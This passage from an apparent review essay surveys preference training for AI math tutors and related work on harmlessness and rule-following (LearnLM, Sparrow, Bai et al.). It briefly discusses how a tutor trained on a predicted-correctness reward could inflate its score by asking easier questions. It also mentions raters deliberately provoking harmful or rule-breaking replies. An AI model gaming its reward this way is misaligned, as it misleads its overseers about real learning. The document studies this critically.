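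Sonkar and colleagues also compared hints with solutions directly, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each word or word fragment a probability of one half on average. They took the first point in a conversation where GPT-4 had answered a mistake with a hint, asked GPT-4 to write a reply that gave the solution instead, and measured the perplexity of both replies.

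| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity of the hint | Perplexity of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| After imitation | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The original model had no real preference between hints and solutions. Training shifted it towards hints, and nearly all of the shift came from imitation. Imitation can make solutions less likely without marking them as worse, because the imitated conversations start with hints and keep solutions for later, and giving hints more probability leaves less for everything else. DPO then made hints slightly more likely and did not change the probability of solutions. Mistral followed the same pattern. Zephyr was the only model in which DPO made solutions noticeably less likely.

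Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, objected to the aim itself. He called this notion of pedagogical alignment "very narrow", expected to find such a tutor very frustrating, and asked for a model of learning that isn't spoonfeeding. The codes partly address his objection, since they allow the tutor to give the solution after repeated failures and to respond to a student's own questions. But the tutor still divides the problem into steps and gives them to the student one at a time, which is probably what Downes means by spoonfeeding. A student who wanted to work out her own approach would get little from this tutor.

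A better reply is that the method doesn't require this style of teaching. A developer who shares Downes's view could prompt a tutor to follow the student's lead, label its replies as preferred, and run the same algorithm. Downes objects to the choice of standard, so an experiment that scores tutors by that standard can't show whether he is right.

### Ranking replies by what the student does next

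Preferred responses can also be chosen for their content rather than their source. *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scored feedback against a rubric and paired higher-scoring feedback with lower-scoring feedback. It also paired feedback on a student's actual wrong answer with feedback meant for a different wrong answer. Both comments in such a pair may be clear and correct, so the preference depends on which one fits the student's error.

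Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, added a prediction of what the student would do next. They worked with MathDial, a dataset in which crowdworkers tutor a student played by GPT-3.5. For each tutor turn they collected four candidates: the crowdworker's own message, one from GPT-4o with detailed instructions on good teaching, and one each from two small Llama models with a generic tutoring prompt. They gave each candidate a score,

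s = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r.

Here y is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, as predicted by a separate model trained on such dialogues, and r is GPT-4o's overall mark out of ten for teaching quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. λ sets the weight of y relative to r, and was 0.5 by default. Two replies formed a pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.1, and the higher-scoring reply was then the preferred one. At λ = 0.5, two replies with the same rubric mark therefore had to differ by more than 20 percentage points in the predicted chance of a correct answer. The 3,080 turns yielded 9,662 pairs, about half of those possible.

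One of their examples shows what the formula rewards. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student correctly calculates that each dozen sells for $60 but counts all of it as profit. The crowdworker reminds the student that the strawberries cost money and asks her to try again. GPT-4o works out that half a dozen costs $25 and makes a $5 profit, then asks for the total profit. The tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues eventually trained asks the student to divide $50 by 2. For these three replies, in order, the predicted chances that the student will answer correctly are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.84, and the rubric marks are 4, 10 and 10. GPT-4o's reply therefore scores 0.795 and the trained tutor's 0.92, a wide enough gap to form a pair.

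The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's turns. They then trained it on preference pairs with DPO and tested the result on 3,101 turns from other MathDial conversations.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Gives a strategic hint | Withholds the final answer | Overall rubric mark (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
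| GPT-4o, prompted with the criteria | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.40 |
| Llama, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 7.20 |
| Llama, SFT on crowdworkers' turns | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 4.73 |
| Llama, SFT on GPT-4o's turns | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.37 |

Training on the preference pairs improved the predicted correctness of students' answers, which imitating GPT-4o had hardly changed, although imitation did bring Llama close to GPT-4o's rubric mark. DPO raised Llama's predicted correctness to 0.65, while GPT-4o reached only 0.49 when instructed to elicit correct responses. Little of the gain came from withholding the final answer, since Llama already did so 94% of the time before training. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor gained mostly by setting concrete tasks that students could manage.

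But a tutor can always make a correct next answer more likely by asking an easier question. Asking the strawberry student to halve $50 draws her attention to the cost, yet she could answer "25" without realizing what was wrong with her $60. Scarlatos and colleagues included the rubric partly to discourage oversimplified questions, and they report that most of the tutor's questions asked for more than simple arithmetic. In the strawberry example, however, GPT-4o gave full marks both to a reply that did half the problem and to one that asked for a single division.

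The model that predicted students' answers when the pairs were made also produced the 0.65, and GPT-4o gave the rubric marks both for training and in the table. So the results show that DPO can raise these two scores, but they are weaker evidence about students. The predictor is only moderately accurate. In 76% of cases, it ranks a turn that led to a correct answer above one that didn't. That figure comes from existing MathDial turns, and the predictor may do worse on the new kind of question that DPO taught the tutor to ask. It also learned from the answers of simulated students.

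Scarlatos and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on the predicted answer, from 0 to 1. As expected, raising it generally increased the predicted chance of a correct answer and lowered the rubric mark. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1 didn't increase the predicted chance, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 made the rubric mark worse, so a little of each signal may help with the other.

Two university students then compared the trained tutor with GPT-4o and the crowdworkers on 50 turns. On average, they ranked the tutor's replies as the most likely to get a correct answer, and they gave it the highest rubric marks, 8.55 against 8.07 for GPT-4o. But the two students' rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement. The predictor's correlation with their rankings was 0.08. If people can't agree on which reply will get a correct answer, asking more of them to choose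 won't produce good labels for that outcome, so researchers would have to observe it or build a better predictor.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) applied the same idea to writing. A model produces several comments on an essay, a simulated student revises the essay after each one, and GPT-4 grades the revisions. The comment that led to the best revision is preferred over the one that led to the worst, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO before the cycle repeats. A revised essay shows more than a single answer does, but a comment that simply supplied better sentences could also be preferred.

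Both experiments show that preference pairs can reflect a measured outcome if someone uses that outcome to rank the responses. DPO works the same way whether a teacher or a formula chose the winner, so a developer could replace the predicted answer with a score on next week's test. Those scores are hard to get because a student who has read the hint can no longer show what she would have done after reading the solution, so each comparison needs many similar students or a model of a student. Pairs also don't record how much better the winning response was, whereas reinforcement learning over whole simulated conversations, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, can keep that information.

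### A reward model for correcting mistakes

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, trained a separate reward model only for replying to a student who has made a mistake in mathematics. They started from MRBench, a set of tutoring dialogues with eight or nine alternative replies each. Annotators had already marked the replies for eight qualities, and the researchers first ranked them by a weighted sum of these marks. Locating the mistake, giving guidance and being coherent each had a weight of 1, while not revealing the answer had a weight of 0.25 and an encouraging tone 0.05.

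Four annotators with at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing then compared replies in pairs and discussed their reasons. They agreed that factual correctness mattered most, followed in order by identifying the mistake, scaffolding, addressing the core misconception, withholding the final answer, and clarity. They also agreed that a tutor should give the solution if scaffolding had already failed.

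The annotators' choices sometimes contradicted the weighted sum. In one dialogue, a student says that 6 times 9 + 2 is 99. The weighted sum is higher for a reply that reminds him to multiply before adding. The annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" because it gets the student to do the thinking. The question may also be a better way to find his mistake. Adding first would have given 66, so the reminder corrects an error that he may not have made.

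Petukhova and Kochmar considered having language models label more pairs, but labels from three leading models matched the annotators' on only 58% to 66% of pairs. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 edit existing replies, so that the edit would determine which reply in each pair was better. The model improved weak replies in one respect, such as how well they located the mistake, and damaged good replies in another, for instance by making them reveal the answer. This produced 11,346 training pairs after they cut back one oversized group. Two people who checked samples agreed with the intended order 97% and 92% of the time.

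The test used 414 pairs ranked by the human annotators, including some whose ranking was inferred from their other choices (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Pukdee and colleagues had warned that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit edited pairs, so performance on this test is better evidence than a good fit to the training data.

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
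| 0.5 billion parameters, weighted-sum pairs only | 68% |
| The same, synthetic pairs only | 69% |
| The same, both sets in full | 69% |
| The same, weighted-sum pairs and edits that better locate the mistake | 74% |
| The same, weighted-sum pairs and edits that better address the misconception | 74% |
| General-purpose reward model, 8 billion parameters | 64% |

A very small model can therefore learn a good deal about what these annotators preferred without seeing any of their comparisons. The general-purpose reward model matched their preferences 64% of the time without special training in tutoring. General quality and good teaching overlap, and the tutoring data added at most ten percentage points to that figure.

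The 74% is probably somewhat too high. Petukhova and Kochmar tried 17 mixtures of training data on this model and compared them on the same 414 pairs, where results ranged from 67% to 74%. The best mixture beat the weighted-sum pairs alone with p = 0.018 and p = 0.005 in two statistical tests. Multiplying even the smaller value by the 16 alternatives, a standard correction for picking the best of many, gives 0.08. The same two mixtures gave only 68% to 70% on two larger models. The 69% from synthetic pairs alone changed less, with 68% and 69% on those models.

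Pairs that differed mainly in whether the reply revealed the answer didn't help. Agreement was 68% with the weighted-sum data alone and 67% after these pairs were added, a difference within the noise. The annotators had ranked withholding the answer fifth of six priorities, so a reward model that learned only to penalize revealing the answer would have missed most of what they cared about.

Even the annotators' preferences depended on what they imagined about the student. In a problem about driving speeds, three preferred a question that would let the student discover the contradiction in his reasoning, while one preferred a reminder that he had only an hour left. Petukhova and Kochmar suggest that the right choice depends on things like the student's confidence and persistence. The annotators had no record of either, and none of them took part as a teacher.

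### A tutor trained on damaged replies

Petukhova and Kochmar next worked with Tien Dat Nguyen to train a tutor with DPO, in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*. They took 5,878 incorrect solutions that language models had written for mathematics datasets and treated them as students' work. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each, with instructions not to reveal the final answer. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each with a different flaw: a factual error, no sign that the solution was wrong, a missed misconception, a revealed answer or less clear wording. This gave 29,390 pairs. The clarity pairs got half the weight because many of their worse replies only paraphrased the good ones.

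The main model, Qwen3-8B, was first trained to imitate about 200,000 tutor turns. In the best version, it also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged 59.7% of its replies factually correct after imitation and 60.1% after DPO. The model often copied a wrong number from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made 20,000 more pairs in which the worse reply had altered numbers. Running DPO again on these pairs raised the figure to 70.1%. A fifth of the original pairs had already contrasted true replies with false ones, but the improvement came from pairs aimed at the model's particular error.

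Two automatic judges then graded the teaching quality of the factually correct replies. In GPT-5's grading, the share that clearly identified the student's mistake rose from 43% after imitation to 57% after the second DPO run. In the grading by LoMTL, a smaller model trained to grade tutors, it rose from 69% to 82%. Their grades differed much more for another model, GPT-4.1-nano. In GPT-5's grading, DPO cut the share of GPT-4.1-nano's replies that made the next step clear from 80% to 38%, but in LoMTL's the share was about 97% both before and after. The grades also differed for GPT-5's own replies, of which 76% passed on this point in GPT-5's grading and 20% in LoMTL's. A judge's leniency towards its own writing may therefore be part of the problem.

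Human judges supported the first stage of training more clearly than the second. Ten people, from master's students in language processing to professors, compared replies to 35 dialogues. They preferred the imitation-trained tutor to the original model in 67.6% of cases. They preferred the DPO tutor to the imitation-trained one in 35.3% of cases, but the remaining cases include ties as well as wins for the imitation-trained tutor.

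The DPO tutor beat GPT-5 in about 19 of 35 dialogues (54.3%). This is a good result for a much smaller model, though the sample is too small to establish a winner. The annotators most often rejected GPT-5's replies for revealing the answer or scaffolding less well. Yet GPT-5 had written the replies that the tutor learned to prefer, under a prompt that forbade giving the final answer. The tutor's own prompt asked only for guidance towards the correct reasoning. If GPT-5 received this second prompt in the comparison, as seems likely, some of its disadvantage came from the instructions. In effect, preference training had given the tutor a lasting tendency to behave as GPT-5 did when prompted to withhold the answer.

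### What the pairs taught and where it failed

In all these experiments, the labels reflect the rule that produced them, and some rules match teaching better than others. Agreement with a GPT-4 tutor is a weak proxy for teaching. A predicted answer is closer to something a student does, and edits that follow annotators' priorities are closer to a considered judgment of what makes a good reply. No experiment checked its labels against what students later learned.

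The small model for correcting mistakes gives the most direct evidence on whether a reward model can learn the objective, and it disagreed with the annotators on at least a quarter of the test pairs. Predicted correct answers rose in Scarlatos and colleagues' experiment, which shows that DPO can also learn a specific signal from preference pairs, whether or not that signal is the right one.

The factuality results for the mistake-correcting tutors give the most revealing evidence about behaviour in new situations. All 29,390 original pairs began with a wrong solution, but about half of the test cases had a correct one. Across nine combinations of model and input, the original DPO run made replies to wrong solutions more accurate in seven and replies to correct solutions less accurate in eight. For GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy on correct solutions fell from 93% to 63%, even though the model was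 told in its input that the student was right and was instructed not to invent errors. In one case, a student had correctly added up the money from a cake sale. The imitation-trained version congratulated him, but the DPO version asked whether 23 slices at $4 meant 23 × 4 or 4 × 23.

The model had probably learned from the pairs to question whatever the student wrote. Questioning was preferred in every comparison where the student was wrong, so the labels did not reward checking the work first. Qwen3-8B lost much less accuracy on correct solutions when it had the same information, and after training on the extra pairs with altered numbers, its accuracy on them reached 82%, above the 78% it had after imitation. More varied pairs may therefore prevent the damage. It is hard to judge from the other experiments how far such training carries over, because Sonkar and colleagues tested their tutors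 on more conversations from the same GPT-4 prompt, and Scarlatos and colleagues tested theirs on more of MathDial.

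## LearnLM: human preferences judged against written teaching instructions

Google has published the fullest account so far of RLHF for teaching. Each conversation opened with a written instruction about how to teach, and Google's raters judged how well the replies followed it, rather than simply choosing the reply they thought taught best.

### From one good tutor to many

The project started with a single idea of good tutoring, set out in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024). Its principles, such as not giving away solutions too early and asking questions to find out what the student understands, came from interviews and workshops with learners and educators. The researchers first tried prompting Google's models to follow these principles. This worked for simple requests, such as using vocabulary that suited a student's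 grade, but they found most teaching too nuanced to describe in a prompt, and the results were inconsistent. They concluded that prompts can move a model only so far from the behaviour it learned in earlier training.

They therefore fine-tuned a model, LearnLM-Tutor, on example conversations. Some were text chats between paid tutors and learners, but their quality was uneven and they included remarks like "looks like our time is up". The final version left these chats out. It learned from dialogues in which language models played both parts, worked maths solutions that the researchers had rewritten as conversations, and a small set of conversations written with teachers. Expert raters preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0, the model it was built on, on four of five broad questions, although the two tutors had different prompts. But learners rated LearnLM-Tutor significantly higher on only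 one of seven questions. The 27 who used it were more confident about applying what they had learned than the 33 who used Gemini.

Jurenka and colleagues considered RLHF the most promising next step, but they saw problems with collecting the preferences. Raters disagree about what good teaching is, and very different replies can be equally good. It was also unclear whether to ask learners, educators or both, and how to combine their answers.

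One such disagreement had already arisen with the team's own tutor. According to feedback, early versions slowed learners down and frustrated them by asking too many unnecessary questions. The team steered later versions away from this, and expert raters then scored those versions lower on avoiding giving away answers too quickly. A tutor with one fixed style has to make the same compromise for every student.

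Later that year, Google's LearnLM Team described a new aim, pedagogical instruction following, in *LearnLM* (2024). Schools, companies and government agencies had responded to the first report, and the team had held more than 20 follow-up interviews. It concluded that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define", because the right behaviour in one setting could be wrong in another, and that the teacher or developer should specify it. Teachers and developers most often wanted a model that would keep to their instructions, including "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get round them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product was too expensive, and the result soon fell behind newer general models.

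### Training on instructions

A developer or teacher sets system instructions in advance, and Gemini gives them priority over anything the student types. Some of these instructions are easy to check, such as a ban on revealing the answer, but others need judgement, such as a request for a motivating tone. According to *LearnLM*, instructions about teaching tend to need judgement, and models follow them less well.

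The team rewrote its example conversations so that each began with its own system instruction, which specifically described how the tutor behaved in that conversation. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them. Suppose that half the tutors in the examples give hints, half give full solutions, and every conversation begins with "You are a helpful tutor". The instruction doesn't help predict which kind of reply comes next, so the best the model can do is give each a probability of one half, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the hint conversations began with "Do not reveal the answer" and the others with "Show the full working", a model that used the instruction could predict the kind of reply every time. This part of the loss could then fall to zero, so training would reward the model for using the instruction.

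In the preference data, each conversation also started from its own teaching instruction, and raters labelled the model's replies by how closely they followed it. The reward model therefore scores a reply given both the conversation and the instruction, so the same reply can score well under one instruction and badly under another. For the student solving 3x + 5 = 20, a question about the "+ 5" should score higher than the full solution under "guide the student without giving answers", but the full solution should score higher under "after two failed attempts, show the working" if she has already failed twice.

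Judging replies against written instructions removes one source of hidden context. Two teachers who disagree about whether to give hints can still agree on whether a reply did what the instruction asked. It also makes some shortcuts less useful to the reward model. For example, always favouring replies that ask questions would fail whenever the instruction called for an explanation. But this only works if the instructions vary enough. If nearly all of them forbade giving answers, a reward model could do well by penalizing answers and ignoring the instruction. *LearnLM* doesn't include the training instructions or the number of preference labels, so outsiders can't check how varied the instructions were.

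The team had trained LearnLM-Tutor on top of a finished Gemini model. For LearnLM, it instead mixed the teaching data into all three stages of Gemini's own later training: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning. The instructions make this possible because the model can learn to withhold answers when a teacher asks for that and to provide them in ordinary conversations. The team says that mixing the data also keeps the model from forgetting other skills, such as reasoning and factual accuracy.

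### What the expert reviewers preferred

To test LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each specifying a subject, a learning goal, a student's personality and a system instruction. In one, a student wants a quick fix for a Python program that miscounts vowels, and the tutor must guide him without giving him any code. People with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors played the students. Each played a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. Other experts with the same qualifications then read the pairs of conversations, rated each tutor on 29 aspects of teaching and said which was better.

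*LearnLM* reports 2,360 conversations, grouped into 1,180 pairs, and 10,192 expert assessments. About three experts reviewed each pair, so the assessment total probably counts each reviewer's three questionnaires separately, one for each conversation and one for the comparison. That would mean roughly 3,400 direct comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about the number of participants, with 186 role-players and 248 reviewers in one passage but 168 and 228 in later ones. The 18 extra role-players might be the 18 medical students from a side study, but that study had only nine reviewers, too few to explain the 20 extra reviewers.

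Reviewers compared tutors on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where 1 meant that LearnLM was slightly better and 3 that it was much better. The team reports the average ratings as percentages, but these are not win rates. The middle column below is based on the assumption that 100% means an average of 3.

| LearnLM compared with | Reviewers' average preference | Approximate points on the scale | Preference of the role-players |
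|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | 0.9 | For LearnLM |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | 0.3 | None substantial |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, LearnLM's base model | +13% | 0.4 | None substantial |

These are all 2024 models. On average, reviewers rated LearnLM less than halfway between equal to its base model and "slightly better". They rated it highest in every category of the teaching rubric, with particularly large leads in active learning, curiosity and getting students to think about their own thinking.

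The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the best evidence about the training, because LearnLM was built from that model and both received the same system instructions. But the 13% reflects everything the team added: example conversations, preference labels and further reinforcement learning. It may also reflect improvements to Gemini's general training data, because the team mixed its own data into that training and the LearnLM version is eight weeks newer than the Gemini version. LearnLM's replies were also longer, averaging 174 words against Gemini's 130. Length is unlikely to explain the whole 13%, since raters preferred LearnLM to Claude, whose replies were slightly longer, and the team found no clear relationship between length and perceived quality.

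*LearnLM* also describes reinforcement learning as "significantly more effective" than supervised fine-tuning for following teaching instructions, on the grounds that preference judgements capture subtle differences in how replies interpret an instruction over a long conversation. This is plausible, since comparisons supply a contrast that examples lack, but the main text gives no supporting figures. The evaluation also didn't include a version trained only on examples, so the 13% can't be credited to preference data in particular.

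The evaluation also did not measure learning. The reviewers read conversations with adults playing students, and none of those adults took a test afterwards. The team acknowledges that it is unclear how well its ratings translate into learning outcomes. Google later examined this question in a trial in UK classrooms.

### LearnLM inside Gemini

LearnLM began as a separate experimental model, but the team wanted its data in Gemini. Gemini 2.0, released in December 2024, included some of that data. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the team had integrated LearnLM's teaching capabilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. It also describes a larger contest with the same design, using 49 scenarios, 1,333 pairs of conversations and identical system instructions for every model. When ties are excluded, expert reviewers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of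 its match-ups with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

This result is weaker evidence about preference training than the comparison between LearnLM and its base. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from its rivals in many ways, including size and general training data, and the contest didn't include a version of it trained without the teaching data. An outside test in *TEAS* (2026) has the same limitation. *TEAS* describes Gemini 3 Pro as including LearnLM's capabilities and credits its good Socratic questioning to specialized training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.5 out of 3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 1.0, but the test had only five questions.

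### The view from the student's seat

The role-players and reviewers in *LearnLM* had the same qualifications and judged the same conversations, but only the reviewers clearly preferred LearnLM to its base model. In the 2025 contest, role-players rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, while reviewers of those conversations favoured Gemini. One educator who had played a student wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* attributes this disagreement to the difference between what students find helpful at the time and what is good teaching.

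The team analysed 203 of the role-players' comments on LearnLM, which partly support this explanation. About a third of those who preferred LearnLM mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred another model. The second group was slightly more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or conversational style. But some thought LearnLM held back too much, and one complained of its reluctance to give answers "when it was clear the student needed it". The role-players were experienced tutors, so this criticism may have been a sound judgement about teaching and not just impatience.

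The study's design may also have widened the gap. Before comparing two conversations, reviewers answered 29 questions about the teaching quality of each, including whether the tutor gave away answers too quickly. Role-players answered a short questionnaire about their experience. The rubric may have helped reviewers notice good teaching, or led them to reward whatever it listed. There were also about three reviewers for every role-player judgement, so a small preference among role-players would have been harder to detect.

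The side study with medical students is another reason for caution. Eighteen students talked to LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach reviewed the conversations. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM, while the students had no decisive preference. Yet the students' averages also favoured LearnLM on all four questions, and their average preference on enjoyment (+9.9%) was larger than the physicians' on teaching quality (+6.1%). The students may have liked LearnLM about as much as the physicians did, but there may have been too few of them, or their opinions may have varied too much, for the study to show it.

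Still, the split matters for anyone collecting preference data, because a reward model trained on the role-players' choices would probably not have learned to score LearnLM's replies much above those of its base model, while one trained on the reviewers' choices probably would have. The reviewers' expertise doesn't by itself show that their choices are better for students. A human tutor who keeps asking questions can rely on trust and some social pressure to keep the student working. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* points out that students treat an AI system more as a service and may look for a shortcut. Reviewers could therefore favour a technique that they know from their own classrooms but that works less well when software uses it.

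### Teaching or obedience

LearnLM's raters had to judge whether a reply followed its instruction, so their labels mainly measure adherence, which can differ from good teaching. In one scenario from the medical study, the tutor is instructed to repeat key information many times, "even if it feels redundant". A rater judging by adherence would have to prefer the repetitive reply, even if she thought it wasted the student's time. Under the reviewers' general rubric, however, tutors get credit for avoiding unnecessary repetition.

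But following a good teaching instruction can require some skill in teaching. In another scenario, the tutor has to offer "scaffolds and hints as needed". The model must judge when the student needs a hint, and a rater must make the same judgement to decide whether the model followed the instruction. Her labels therefore reflect her views on teaching, because she has to interpret "as needed". From many such cases, the reward model could learn what usually helps a struggling student, and the tutor could use that knowledge under new instructions.

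LearnLM's high marks on the rubric are consistent with this, since some instructions didn't mention every quality on it. In the polynomial scenario, for example, the instruction calls for probing questions but not for a plan for the conversation, which also earns marks on the rubric. But *LearnLM* doesn't separate the qualities each instruction mentioned from those it didn't, so it isn't clear how much of LearnLM's advantage came from following instructions.

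A sharper experiment would change only the instruction. Tutors for the same algebra student could be told to give hints, to give full solutions at once, or only that she has a test on Friday and must work alone. A model that follows instructions should comply in the first two cases. The third instruction doesn't specify a teaching method. A model that had learned to pursue the student's later success should still prepare her for the test, while one that had learned only to follow teaching instructions might answer like an ordinary assistant. Google's evaluations gave every tutor instructions about how to behave, so they offer little evidence about the third case.

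The team probably didn't want a model that always tries to teach, since its method ties tutoring to system instructions so that Gemini can still answer ordinary questions directly. This may work better for schools, because the teacher decides what kind of help students get and a student can't easily overrule her. It does less for someone studying alone with a general chatbot, who may not know what to ask for. It also still requires someone to put good teaching into words, the difficulty that led Jurenka and colleagues to give up on prompts. *LearnLM* acknowledges that prompting has shortcomings but expects it to remain the best option for developers.

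### The case for real students

Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) disagree in *TeachLM*, arguing that no finite set of instructions can capture how a good tutor adapts to different students. They base this partly on experience at Polygence, a company Perczel and Chow run that pairs students with expert tutors for research projects. In 2024 the company built a tutor by prompting GPT-4, and each new situation led to more elaborate instructions. Even after months of work, the model didn't reliably vary the number of its questions or avoid long blocks of text.

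Perczel and colleagues also see a gap in LearnLM's early training data. Dialogues written by language models may contain good tutoring moves, but they don't fully capture how real students learn, and paid adults are poor at pretending to be students. Polygence has more than 100,000 hours of sessions between real students and tutors, from projects that typically last four to six months. The researchers used this data to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to imitate the tutors. They trained another model to imitate the students, and tested the tutor models in conversation with it.

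Human tutors in the data averaged 72 words per turn, and their students did almost 30% of the talking. Most unmodified language models used 150 to 300 words per turn, and their simulated students did 5% to 15% of the talking. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the student's share and lengthened the conversations by half, and the fine-tuned models gathered more information about the student's background.

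These results show that the models learned to imitate human tutors in several measurable ways, which is roughly what one would expect, since the training conversations, the simulated student and the human benchmark all came from Polygence. The only people who tried the tutors were team members playing students. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies and that a prompted model could in principle score well on them, but they compared the trained tutors with off-the-shelf models, not with models prompted to be brief and ask one question at a time. They also have a commercial interest in the value of Polygence's records.

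Jurenka and colleagues at Google found their paid tutoring chats of limited use, partly because human tutors behave differently from how an AI tutor should. Perczel and colleagues removed personal anecdotes and references to the tutor's body from their transcripts, but the students may still have kept talking because of a relationship they had built with a person over months. Students may not respond the same way to a model that copies the tutor's messages.

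TeachLM used no preference data. Its developers plan to use RLHF next and to collect feedback from students on the platform, which would provide judgements from people who are trying to learn. But if real students react as Google's role-players did, their ratings may not favour the tutor that experts would choose. Polygence could also look at project outcomes, since more than 80% of completed projects end in something the student can show, such as a paper, a podcast or a device. These outcomes would need careful interpretation, because a tutor can get more projects finished by doing more of the student's work.

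## Experiments with other specific objectives: rules, harmlessness, style and character

Researchers have also used human judgements to train language models to refuse harmful requests, follow specific rules, write like a particular professor and stay in character. A rater can usually tell from a reply alone whether it is threatening or sounds like the professor, but not what a student will be able to do next week. If preference training works mainly when raters can see success in the reply, good results with rules or style are weak evidence that it can train a model to teach.

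### Helpful and harmless data kept apart

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The helpfulness dataset grew to about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness dataset to about 44,000.

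Reward models trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get half the pairs right, so these models had learned preferences that often opposed the raters' choices. When someone asks for a robbery plan, for example, the more detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful. This is good evidence that comparisons can record a specific objective, since changing the prompts and the question put to raters was enough to reverse which reply scored higher in many pairs. Helpfulness seems to conflict less with teaching, since a general-purpose reward model did better than chance on Petukhova and Kochmar's tutoring pairs.

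A single reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the data, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not make the model worse at summaries or at the other two objectives. The prompts probably helped the model tell which objective applied, because a request for a robbery plan rarely looks like a request for a recipe. A student's algebra question can look the same as an engineer's, so a tutoring mixture needs some other signal of when to teach, such as LearnLM's system instructions.

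The harmlessness data contained few examples of a good response to a bad situation. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from it, so the conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters pick the better reply. A tutoring dataset could easily have the same flaw if raters only marked which of two replies gave away more, because they would produce little data on what a good hint looks like.

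The same group's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), used human comparisons only for helpfulness. A language model judged harmlessness using written principles, which made the standard explicit. In the earlier project, the researchers' choices had matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, replaced the open question about harm with 23 short written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Their system, Sparrow, was a question-answering chatbot built at DeepMind on a 70-billion-parameter language model. Some raters each received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. Others chose the best of several replies. One reward model predicted whether a reply broke a rule, another predicted which replies raters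 would prefer, and reinforcement learning used the sum of their scores as the reward.

Sparrow's training needed the rule labels, which are yes-or-no judgments rather than comparisons. Raters liked the replies of a version trained on the general preferences alone much more than the original model's, but that version broke more rules. Many of the raters who supplied those preferences had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them. When Sparrow was trained with both the preference and rule rewards, and the reward models picked the best of eight candidate replies, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

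To test whether specific rules give better labels, Glaese and colleagues had raters judge the same conversations both for violations of specific rules and for harm in general. Raters agreed more about whether the model had broken any specific rule (0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than about whether it had said anything harmful (0.37). A classifier given the rule along with the conversation also beat one trained to detect harm in general. It ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77%, and still did so 81% of the time when trained on half the data. The two classifiers used different training methods, however, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gap.

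Specific rules only cover what someone thought to write down. Raters looked for harm of any kind in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these contained something that no specific rule covered. Sparrow's raters had worked from a fixed list of rules. LearnLM later loosened this limit by having its raters check whether the model followed whatever instruction opened the conversation.

Training also failed to improve compliance with five of the rules, the ones against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these to protect raters from upsetting material. They also suspected that Sparrow's web searches returned convincing support for medical advice and stereotypes.

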